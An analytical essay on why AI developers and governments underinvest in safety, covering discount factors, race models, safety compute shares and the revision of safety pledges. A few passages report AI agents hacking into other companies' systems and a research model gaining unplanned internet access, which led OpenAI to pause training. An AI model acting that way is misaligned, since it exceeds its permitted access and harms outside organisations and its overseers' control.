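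Caring about later generations also raises the recommended spending. If the person gives weight to one future generation as large as the present one, it is 29.5% of GDP at a 1% risk in Jones's original calculation and 2.7% in the corrected one. In the corrected calculation, a selfish person would spend nothing.

Jones varied the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years but kept the annual discount factor at 0.99, so the paper does not show what an impatient person would pay. The next table applies the running example's discount factors to a person with 40 years to live. It values each year of life at about 5.4 times a year's consumption, as Jones's figures imply. The last two columns show the smallest risk at which a first contribution is worth its cost, assuming everyone contributes and spending is as effective as in Jones's fuller version.

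| Patience of the person | Share of one year's consumption worth giving up to remove 1 percentage point of risk, danger in 1 year | The same, danger in 10 years | Smallest risk worth paying to reduce, danger in 1 year | The same, danger in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the developers (0.80) | 22% | 3% | 13% | 99% |
| As the government (0.95) | 89% | 51% | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| As the public (0.98) | 145% | 101% | 2.0% | 2.9% |

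People with short horizons have more reason to pay for safety when the danger is near, but still less than patient people do. The most impatient person would pay more than seven times as much if the danger were one year away instead of ten. That is still only 15% of what the most patient person would pay, because the impatient person also discounts the decades of life after the danger. All three would gain from contributing at Gan's lower risk of 25% within 18 months, but only the person as patient as the public would gain at a risk of 5% in ten years.

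A catastrophe can cost an AI company's shareholders no more than the company is worth, while its staff could lose their lives. The table may therefore describe an impatient employee better than it describes the company, whose low discount factor may come from fear of losing its market position.

### What customer demand supports

Companies also pay for some safety work because it is profitable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms. In one example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots may give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such accidents lose an agency money or damage its reputation, and more safety training makes them rarer.

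The provider first decides how much to spend on making its model safer, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others. Because part of each agency's gain comes at its rivals' expense, the agencies together spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit.

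The provider may spend too little on safety because its safety training helps every agency, but it recovers only part of that benefit through the negotiated fees. A legal minimum level of safety raises investment in the model. If the minimum is strict, though, lower profits may slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy applies these results only to everyday accidents, not to catastrophic risks. The model also has no discounting, but its examples suggest why an impatient company might still fund this work. A chatbot that stops giving bad advice saves money within months. Protection against a loss of control is a public good, so customers have much less reason to pay extra for it. Market demand is therefore likely to support the parts of the safety stock that prevent visible failures in current products, but not much of the long-term work.

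### Actual and proposed safety shares

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) gives a rare measurement of the share of a developer's compute that goes to safety. Safety work used about 6% of the company's compute for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes's *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic considers the estimate conservative, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports its caveat that some safety research depends more on people than on compute. The estimate covers only one week, and Gan notes that the company relied on best-effort labels to sort the work.

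Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported on a new system that watches the company's models for dangerous behaviour. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the 20% is relative to the compute used to run the monitored models, not to all the company's machines. This figure is separate from OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute for safety research.

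Counting published papers would not fill the gap. A commenter in the online discussion *how much of ai labs research is safety* points out that leading developers rarely publish research that would make the most advanced models more capable. Safety would therefore make up a larger share of their publications than of their work.

Proposed shares are much higher than 6%. In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project suggests legal minimums for the shares of a company's total compute that go to customers and to safety research. For example, minimums of 70% for customers and 25% for safety research would leave at most 5% for capability research. The project would start with a safety minimum of about 5% and raise it once the rules work, and it recommends trials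 at 5% to 20%.

Under this proposal, companies would have to publish the results of the safety work and most of the code. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it hard to tell safety research from capability research. A company that used the safety compute to improve its models would have to share the improvements with its competitors, so it would have little reason to try. However, companies may keep their most advanced methods out of published experiments, which could make the safety work less relevant to the models that matter most.

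The figures refer to different totals, so the table converts them to a common one. Where necessary, the conversion assumes that safety and capability research together use 55% of a company's compute, as they do at full speed in Gan's scenario. It also treats a share of a research budget as the same share of research compute.

| Safety share | Of research and development compute | Of all compute |
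|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | 6% | 3% |
| Gan, full speed (assumed) | 9% | 5% |
| AI Futures Project, trials | 9–36% | 5–20% |
| Gan, constant share at the 11.5% service budget | 23% | 15% |
| Bengio and colleagues | 33% | 18% |
| Gan, first stage of the two-stage plan | 34% | 26% |
| AI Futures Project, full minimum | 83% | 25% |

The proposal by Bengio and colleagues sets aside about the same share of research as the first stage of Gan's two-stage plan, although it also covers ethical use and has no end date. The AI Futures Project's full minimum gives safety about the same share of total compute as Gan's first stage. Unlike that stage, it takes all the extra safety compute from capability research and gives customers more than they had.

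In Gan's model, cutting capability research from 50% to 5% of compute would lengthen the takeoff period from 18 to 33 months, a delay of 15 months that misses the 12-month deadline. The AI Futures Project expects the safety work to advance capability as much as another 5% of compute would. With that included, the delay is about ten months, so the plan meets the deadline only because some of the safety work also advances capability.

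## How much underinvestment comes from impatience and how much from rivalry

Under the rules compared so far, a planner, a majority or a regulator decides for the whole group. Without a group decision, each actor decides only how much of the shared stock to use for itself. In the running example, this cuts the investment share from 45.8% to 21.5%. Making everyone as patient as the public would recover less than three percentage points of that loss.

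### When each actor draws for itself

The theory comes from fisheries. *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models two countries that fish the same waters, each knowing that both catches affect next year's stock. Later economists extended the model to more countries, and *A great fish war model with asymmetric players* (Breton and Keoula, 2014) compares cooperation with non-cooperation when the countries have different discount rates. The standard version has logarithmic utility and a stock with diminishing returns, so it fits the running example without changes.

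Suppose each actor takes the others' rules as given. Actor i then chooses its consumption c_i to maximise

ln c_i + δ_i a_i ln K_{t+1}, with a_i = α / (1 − αδ_i)

where K_{t+1} is next year's stock, as before. The best choice is

c_i = K_{t+1} × (1/(αδ_i) − 1)

An actor who owned the whole stock would choose the same ratio between what it uses and what it leaves. The trouble is that all three actors now do this with one stock. Adding up their consumption and next year's stock gives the whole yield, so

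investment share = 1 / [1 + Σ (1/(αδ_i) − 1)]

At α = 0.5, the developers take 1.50 units for every unit left in the stock, the government 1.11 and the public 1.04, for a total of 3.65. The developers get 32.3% of the yield, the government 23.8% and the public 22.4%, which leaves 21.5% for investment. The evaluation team would spend about two and a half months a year on new tests and training, compared with five and a half under the time-consistent social optimum.

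The public uses too much of the team's time even though it is patient. If it gives up some of that time this year, the team can do more next year, but the developers and the government will use part of the extra capacity.

If all three actors had the public's discount factor of 0.98, the investment share would be 24.3%, and it would reach only 25% if nobody discounted the future. For equally patient actors, the formula matches the one in *A Coalitional Great Fish War Model with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, where Alderborn and Marín-Solano (2025) show that cooperation always leaves more fish in the sea.

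Cooperation and patience together would give 49.0%, which is 27.5 percentage points more than the actors reach on their own. Cooperation supplies 24.2 of those points if it is added before patience and 24.7 if it is added after, so rivalry accounts for about nine tenths of the gap. Rivalry's share is smaller when returns to safety work diminish more slowly.

| α | Each draws for itself | The same, all as patient as the public | Cooperation, patience unchanged | Cooperation, all as patient as the public | Part of the gap due to impatience, average of both orders |
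|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11.0% | 12.2% | 27.4% | 29.4% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 21.5% | 24.3% | 45.8% | 49.0% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 59.1% | 71.4% | 84.2% | 88.2% | 28% |
| 1.0 | 75.6% | 94.2% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 46% |

In the last row, which best represents a durable stock, making everyone patient reduces underinvestment almost as much as cooperation does. Someone who thinks that safety institutions last and keep producing benefits therefore has good reason to worry about short horizons.

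The comparison also assumes that what one actor takes does not benefit the others. That is roughly right when a company uses evaluators' time to clear its own model for release. But if every clearance protected everyone equally, the developers would use the team's time until only 40% was left for investment, their preferred share, and the other actors would add nothing to the team's routine work. Making everyone as patient as the public would raise the share to 49%, so impatience would account for all of the underinvestment. Free-riding would return if each actor had to pay for new tests out of its own budget.

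Evidence from real fisheries is mixed. Alderborn and Marín-Solano cite a study of Brazilian shrimp fishermen in which impatient fishermen used equipment more likely to deplete the fishing grounds. But in a study from Zanzibar, impatient fishermen exploited the stock less, possibly because they had invested less in equipment. An impatient AI company might likewise spend less on the data centres that let it move fast.

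### What drives a race between companies

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the takeoff model from the previous section to three competing companies. Each company chooses a constant share of its compute for capability research, with 5% going to safety research and the rest to serving customers. A catastrophe at any of the companies destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, half the industry's value goes to the winner of a commercial prize, and the companies split the other half equally.

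Finishing early improves a company's chance of winning but does not guarantee it. A company that finishes a year before two evenly matched rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three finish together. Each company maximises

probability of survival × e^(−rT) × (prize × chance of winning + its other value)

where T is the month in which it finishes and r is its monthly discount rate.

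The key quantity is what Gan calls the value of a month, which is how much the total hazard H falls if the takeoff period lasts one month longer. At full speed this value is 8.3%, so an extra month lowers H by 0.083 and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. A month is worth less when development is already slow, because safety knowledge has removed much of the hazard.

Finishing one month earlier raises the value of a company's future by 2.75%, of which 0.25% comes from waiting less and 2.5% from a better chance of the prize. If only one company speeds up, the industry's hazard rises by a third as much as if all three did. Each company therefore keeps speeding up until a month of delay by the whole industry would be worth three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. If the companies had to follow a common rule, speeding up would gain them only the 0.25%, because it would not improve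 anyone's chance of winning. They would accept delay until the value of another month fell to that level.

| Source of the incentive to race | Percent a month |
|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.25 |
| Harm to the other two companies, which each company ignores | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | 7.5 |
| Total | 8.3 |

Racing companies put 50% of their compute into capability research and complete the takeoff in 18 months. A common rule would reduce that share to 0.06%, lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe to 6%. This rule maximises the companies' joint value, which excludes anyone else's losses.

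The contest accounts for 91% of the incentive in the table, but this overstates its separate effect. The 7.5% is the prize gain of 2.5% multiplied by three because of the harm each company ignores. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement the common rule would bring. If companies first counted all the harm from their own research, the probability would fall to 33%, and removing the contest would then bring the remaining 39% of the improvement. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%.

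If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest explains 69% of the improvement when removed first and 20% when removed second. The average is 44%, so ignored harm explains more of the improvement than the contest does. Neither split includes impatience, because the common rule uses the same discount rate as the racing companies.

Rivalry also reduces what safety investment achieves. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5% to 25%, the companies respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, the most possible with that safety share. The probability of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%, whereas it would be 4.1% if the companies also followed a common rule on research.

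### What changes if the companies are less patient

Gan assumes a discount rate of 0.25% a month. This is 3% a year, or a discount factor of 0.97, which makes the companies almost as patient as the public in the running example. The paper's tables vary the prize, the level of risk and the length of the takeoff period, but not this rate. Removing this remaining impatience would achieve little, because the probability of catastrophe would still be about 70% with no discounting at all.

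The developers' discount factor of 0.80 corresponds to a discount rate of 1.86% a month. If the companies were that impatient and the contest stayed as it was, the incentive to race would rise from 8.3% to 13.1% a month. They would give capability research all the compute not reserved for safety, finish in 14.6 months and face an 81% probability of catastrophe.

But Gan sets the strength of the contest at whatever level, on top of discounting and ignored harm, makes the companies choose a 50% research share. If the companies are more impatient, a weaker contest is enough to produce that share. Discounting at 1.86% a month accounts for 1.9 of the 8.3 points and ignored harm for 3.7, leaving only 2.7 for the contest. With a discount factor below about 0.72, impatience and ignored harm would explain the whole race without any prize.

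We therefore can't tell from the speed of the race whether the prize or impatience is driving it. The scenario also assumes that speed. Gan's finding that the contest is the main cause holds for companies with ordinary discount rates, but not for companies as impatient as the developers in the running example.

In another model, patience does not affect when a race should end. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, consider two companies that each decide when to permanently stop developing more powerful technology. Going a little further raises all of a company's future profits by some percentage, but also adds a chance of losing all of them. Both effects apply to the same stream of future profits, so the discount rate cancels out. If each company can immediately see when the other stops, the limits on how far the technology advances are the same for patient and impatient companies.

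That result depends on the danger ending when development stops. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), AI models that are too far ahead of safety work remain dangerous during a pause. If the danger grows as capability pulls further ahead, patient companies are more likely to hold back because they care more about later risk. If the danger is the same however large the gap, the discount rate again has no effect on whether racing or restraint can last. For some levels of risk, two companies with the same discount rate can settle into either racing or restraint.

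*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some direct evidence of how people respond to a rival. It analyses the choices of 338 people playing a race in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely for a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

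The odds of a player making an unsafe choice were almost twice as high after the opponent had made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured separately, did not predict their choices.

These findings come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after the data failed to support their planned hypotheses. The researchers did not measure patience, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The experiment therefore shows that rivalry can change people's behaviour, but it does not show whether rivalry matters more than impatience.

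### What can look like impatience

A developer as patient as the public can behave as if its annual discount factor were 0.80 simply because it fears losing its place in the race. Putting that 0.80 into Gan's model would count the rivalry twice, once in the discount factor and once in the contest. With its underlying factor of 0.98, the developer discounts the future by only 0.17% a month, and nearly all of its incentive to race would come from the prize.

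Impatience can also intensify rivalry. A research summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, HKUST (2022), describes a model in which high discount rates make future cooperation worth less to companies, so they compete harder for money now and undercut each other's profit margins. The study covers ordinary product markets, but the same mechanism could intensify an AI race when investors demand quick returns.

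Required returns can also be high for reasons other than impatience or risk. *Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) compares the required returns companies gave on conference calls with the companies' own estimates of their cost of capital. The two often differed, partly because of market power and risk, and changes in the cost of capital took many years to affect required returns. A company that demands 15% a year may therefore be slow to update its required return rather than impatient.

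Beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive can also resemble impatience. Suppose a patient official thinks there is an 18% chance each year that AI will make a five-year safety programme useless. The official values 100 units of benefit from the completed programme at 34 units today, about the same as someone with a discount factor of 0.80 who expects the programme to work. But the official should be eager to fund work that can finish before AI arrives, and may support the longer programme after seeing evidence that AI is further away. An impatient person would discount every delayed benefit, including those unrelated to AI.

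Market prices do not separate these explanations either. A commenter in the online discussion *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* accepts that low interest rates are some evidence that most investors do not expect human-level AI soon, but points out that rates alone are not enough to infer their beliefs. Rates also depend on how patient people are and how useful they expect extra money to be after AI arrives.

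Disagreement about the size of the risk has a similar effect. In Gan's model, the value of a month at racing speed falls from 8.3% to 1.7% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. At 10%, it is 0.63%, which is less than the 0.75% a month that comes from discounting and ignored harm even without a contest. Companies that believed the 10% figure would therefore race at least as fast even if there were no prize and they discounted the future at only 3% a year. An observer who thought the risk was 75% could easily mistake them for reckless or short-sighted.

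Companies may also race because they do not trust their rivals to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, companies race until disaster strikes if each thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop. If they trust each other more, the same companies can both stop immediately. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Their answers committed neither of them to anything, but they fit a problem of trust better than one of impatience.

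### Remedies for impatience, the prize and rivalry

In Gan's model, making companies more patient, making the prize less important and binding every company to a common rule have very different effects. The table shows the recalculated probability of catastrophe for two sets of companies that race equally fast. One set races because the prize is very attractive, and the other mainly because its companies are impatient and ignore harm.

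| Change | Discount rate of 3% a year, strong contest | Discount factor of 0.80, weaker contest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| Companies become as patient as the public | 73% | 37% |
| No contest for the prize | 12% | 57% |
| Common rule that maximises the companies' joint value | 6% | 24% |
| Common rule chosen with the public's discount factor | 5% | 5% |

Long-term bonuses or more patient shareholders would do little for the first set of companies, but could halve the risk for the second. Removing the contest would help the first set much more than the second. A common rule works best in both cases, so a government can favour one without first finding out why the companies are racing. But it matters who sets the rule, because impatient companies would choose a much faster pace than the public would.

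Weakening the contest is more realistic than removing it. Gan finds that if the prize were a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, and the companies discounted at 3% a year, the research share would fall to 8.4% and the probability of catastrophe to 49%. More companies would strengthen the contest, and publishing all capability findings immediately would remove it.

Convincing one company to slow down is much less effective than binding all three to a common rule. If one company adopts the rule's research share of 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if all three followed it.

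None of these remedies corrects a mistaken belief about the risk. Even a patient company has little reason to support a common rule if it expects no catastrophe. Better evidence could change its mind, but a longer bonus period would not. Gan's paper on compute allocation cites 2023 work by Guerreiro and colleagues showing that taxes also fall short when developers disagree about the risk. A tax high enough to slow a worried company may not slow one that sees little danger, whereas a limit on research shares applies to both.

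## Safety pledges by developers and governments, and their revision

A company or government can go back on a safety pledge because it sees that rivals are not following, learns something that makes the pledge look mistaken, or comes under new leadership. None of these reasons involves averaging different discount factors, and each should produce a different pattern.

| Explanation | When the change should come | What should change |
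|---|---|---|
| The cost falls due | As the bill approaches, even if nothing else is new | The near-term sacrifice, while promises about the distant future survive |
| Rivals do not follow | When rivals pull ahead or refuse a similar promise | Whatever slows the company down, until rivals match it |
| New information | After a test result, a failed trial or an accident | Only what the information bears on, which may become stricter |
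| New people decide | After an election or a change of management | Whatever the newcomers value less |

### OpenAI's compute pledge

In *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team that would try to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work.

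The phrase "secured to date" fixed the pledge at 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, the pledged amount would fall from 20% of the total to 5% after one year and just over 1% after two.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published in Fortune, reported that the team never received anything close to 20%. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. The company dissolved the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2% of compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

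One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little until mid-2026 without breaking its pledge.

OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, which resembles the theory's sequence of planners who each choose afresh. In each quarter the chips had an immediate use elsewhere, while the benefit of the research lay years away. This supports the first explanation, but the other three also have some evidence behind them:

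- Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote on resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A company might favour products because it is impatient or because it fears its rivals.
- Five sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman and then lost influence when Altman returned. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.
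- Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said after Leike left that they would put more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work. They may have learned that testing was more useful, but they explained this only after the refusals.

OpenAI did not accept that it had dropped the pledge. In 2024 Senator Brian Schatz's office published a letter asking what share of OpenAI's compute went to safety research. OpenAI answered that it would still devote 20% of its compute to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Altman said the pledge covered safety efforts "across the entire company" in a post quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024).

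The 2023 announcement partly supports Altman, because it said the company expected many teams to contribute. However, it promised the compute for controlling superintelligent AI, and described this as additional to work on the safety of current models. If any safety work counts, the promise is much easier to meet, so a company can weaken a pledge this way without withdrawing it.

OpenAI's quarterly compute records could show which explanation is right. If its refusals of the team's compute requests clustered around rivals' product launches, that would point to competition. If it refused steadily while its plans for later years still included the full amount, that would match the theory's prediction.

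### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0 removed that unconditional commitment on 24 February 2026.

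Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement: tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the requirements planned for more capable models. The announcement cites a RAND report that calls the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible".

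The policy's later text gives more weight to rivals' behavior. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic was preparing for what rivals might do.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a more personal account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describing the change mainly as fixing design flaws. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the requirements by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. So the company revised the promise shortly before it might have become very expensive to keep.

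Karnofsky also thought that a pause would be wrong on its merits, because others would not follow and the evidence of danger would be too ambiguous to persuade governments to act. The policy attributes the change to "a collective action problem", but Karnofsky does not regard the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. A promise to pause if rivals also pause would help with a coordination problem, but not if the developers would race anyway.

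Critics of flexible policies expect companies to make the wrong choice at critical moments, so they want companies to bind themselves in advance. Karnofsky accepts that vague policies leave room for motivated reasoning, but replies that a rigid promise can commit a company to something that does little for safety. Staff may then satisfy the promise's wording while neglecting its purpose. He also points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, though the company was responsible for giving many readers a different impression.

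Ambiguous tests alone cannot explain the revision. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer show that its models posed little risk of helping people make biological weapons, so it introduced stronger safeguards. More than nine months later it still could not show that the risk was high, but it kept the safeguards, saying their cost was reasonable. It gave up the unconditional promise when caution might have meant stopping for years. Rivalry and the burden of caution explain these different choices better than the quality of the tests does.

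It is also uncertain whether a lone pause would make the world less safe, as Anthropic fears. In Gan's racing model, one company slowing down alone still lowers the probability of catastrophe, though far less than a common rule would. But the companies in the model are all equally careful, so it does not capture the danger of leaving the lead to the least careful one.

Version 3.4 retains two conditional promises that could test Anthropic's explanation. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will delay until it matches their safeguards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it does not promise to do so in a close race with a careless rival. Accepting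 a costly delay to match careful rivals would support Anthropic's explanation, while refusing would suggest that cost was the main obstacle.

### OpenAI's training pauses

Constantin reported that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks in August 2026, while Anthropic saw no need to do the same. Yet both companies had disclosed incidents in which their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

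OpenAI stopped again from 20 September to 1 October, this time halting both training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a research model had gained limited internet access. Frontier training resumed without live internet access.

New information best explains both pauses. OpenAI accepted the delays although its rivals could continue, so competition does not rule out every unilateral pause. But the pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and the first affected only some training, so they do not show what OpenAI would do if safety required a year's delay. The new monitoring system is a better test of OpenAI's patience because it keeps using compute after the immediate concern has passed.

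### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes much of its text. Each company pledges to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, and to have an internal team check that these controls work. An independent outside party also assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees the process.

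The companies will meet regularly to develop common standards, and the text leaves open whether these steps should become law. For now the Accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", Hindustan Times reported. The chief executives of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. In the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

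Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race. It sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each company gains as much as before from finishing first. A voluntary speed limit would not help much either, because each company would still gain by breaking it.

Audits may make safety work more effective, but in Gan's model the companies use part of the improvement to go faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept the same pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their compute, which brings the probability back up to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tested, the faster pace cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk. The model does not measure how well audits or board committees work, and the Accord does not require companies to publish the results.

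The Accord is too recent to count as a pledge that has held. It may also last only because it requires little that a later manager would want to undo. Its first serious test will come when an auditor finds a fault that a company can fix only by delaying an important release.

### Government institutes and reviews

Britain's Conservative government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a taskforce with an initial £100 million. The government promised to keep annual funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the institute, but in February 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute and shifted its emphasis towards crime and national security.

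The American institute started with much less money. The Biden administration created it in late 2023, and Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024. In August of that year Altman said that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the institute early access to its next model. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and gave it a mandate stressing national security and American competitiveness. Both institutes survived a change of government, but their priorities changed, which fits the explanation that different people were now making the decisions.

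Trump abolished Biden's federal review of advanced models in January 2025 and revived the idea in a weaker form 17 months later, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). A draft order in May 2026 would have given the government 90 days to examine a model before release. Trump delayed signing after the industry objected, and the order of 2 June cut the period to 30 days.

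A new president ended the first review. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes how concern about AI-enabled cyberattacks helped to bring it back. Competition then helped to weaken it. Newsday (2026) reported that Trump had postponed the signing ceremony over fears that such a policy could reduce America's technological lead, and that developers take part voluntarily.

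In September the detailed rules for this review were still secret, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and its partners asked Trump to publish them. Until a government publishes such rules, outsiders cannot tell whether it is keeping its promise or has quietly changed it. A legal basis would make at least some changes visible, and the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* has a section on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

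### Promises that held

Developers have kept several smaller promises. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to publishing a report on the risk of sabotage for each clearly more capable model. It did so for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). By April it had also launched the ambitious security research projects it had promised in February.

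In the same log, Anthropic admits small failures. In 2024 it finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one encouraged rushed work. The extension could be a sensible response to experience or a way to make the commitment less demanding, and the best evidence would be whether the later evaluations were better.

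In a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, OpenAI promised that the non-profit foundation that controls the company would appoint, within a year, one more director who did not also sit on the company's board. The foundation kept this promise about six weeks before the deadline by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, as the critical campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) acknowledges.

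These promises specified an action that outsiders could check, and the one to California also had a fixed deadline and an official who could object. They also required much less than committing a fifth of a company's compute or pausing for several years. The record therefore cannot show whether precise wording and outside checks would have preserved the more demanding pledges too.

### Making a pledge harder to revise

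The money has to be protected well before it is due to be spent. In the running example, after year 5 the planner no longer wants to do the work on new tests planned for year 10. A legislature with the same preferences would therefore have to set the money aside by year 5, and a three-year budget voted in year 8 would be too late.

A multi-year appropriation gives an institute several years' funding at once. A later legislature can usually cancel it, but must do so visibly rather than just not renewing the funding. The drawback is that a programme may keep the money after better uses for it appear. Britain reduced that risk by making its promise to its institute conditional on continuing need, but the condition also gave later ministers a reason to cut the funding.

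An endowment goes further by transferring the money to a separate body. Paying 1 unit a year forever, starting now, requires about 34 units up front at a 3% return after inflation. If all three actors benefit from the spending, they gain collectively from creating the endowment, but only the public values the spending highly enough to pay for it alone. Once the fund exists, impatient actors can no longer save money by stopping the payments. However, its founding purpose may keep it funding a line of research that no longer matters.

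A developer could also prepay for compute and let an independent safety body control its use. This would prevent quarterly refusals like those Kahn described. But a fixed purchase becomes a smaller share of a growing total, and the machines may not suit later research. According to Gan's paper on compute allocation, Anthropic warns investors that it may hold computing infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. A percentage pledge keeps pace with growth but requires accounts that separate safety work from everything else, and Anthropic plans its compute as a single pool.

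Independent boards keep more flexibility because their members can respond to new evidence, but others may be able to overrule or replace them. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, but after a staff revolt he returned and several directors left. Nine of the 11 directors of OpenAI's foundation also serve on the company's board. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the scaling policy propose changes to it. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, before approving them, but the Trust cannot block changes under that rule.

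Later contracts can also undermine a pledge. OpenAI's charter promised that the company would stop competing with a safety-minded project close to building human-level AI and would help it instead. In *OpenAI #16*, Zvi relays Dario Amodei's account of discovering, while he worked at OpenAI, that a deal gave Microsoft, an investor, the power to block mergers. Amodei thought this betrayed most of the charter. Altman does not remember the confrontation that followed. A commitment device therefore has to restrict later agreements with investors as well as later budgets.

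### The cost of lost flexibility

In the running example, a permanent commitment can lead to large losses when knowledge changes. Suppose the group permanently commits to investing 48.1% of the yearly yield because it believes that α, which measures how slowly returns diminish, is 0.5. If it is right, it gains only about 0.2% of the yearly benefit. If α turns out to be 0.3, a flexible group would invest only 27.4%, and the committed group loses the equivalent of about 10% of the yearly benefit. Limiting the commitment to five years reduces that loss to about 2%.

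Gan's results are more favourable to early commitment. If safety work does not also advance capability, choosing a constant compute split in advance adds at most 0.28 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe at any service budget tested, and at most 1.13 points when Gan varies other parts of the model. If safety work does advance capability, the choice adds 7.2 to 10.7 points in those variants.

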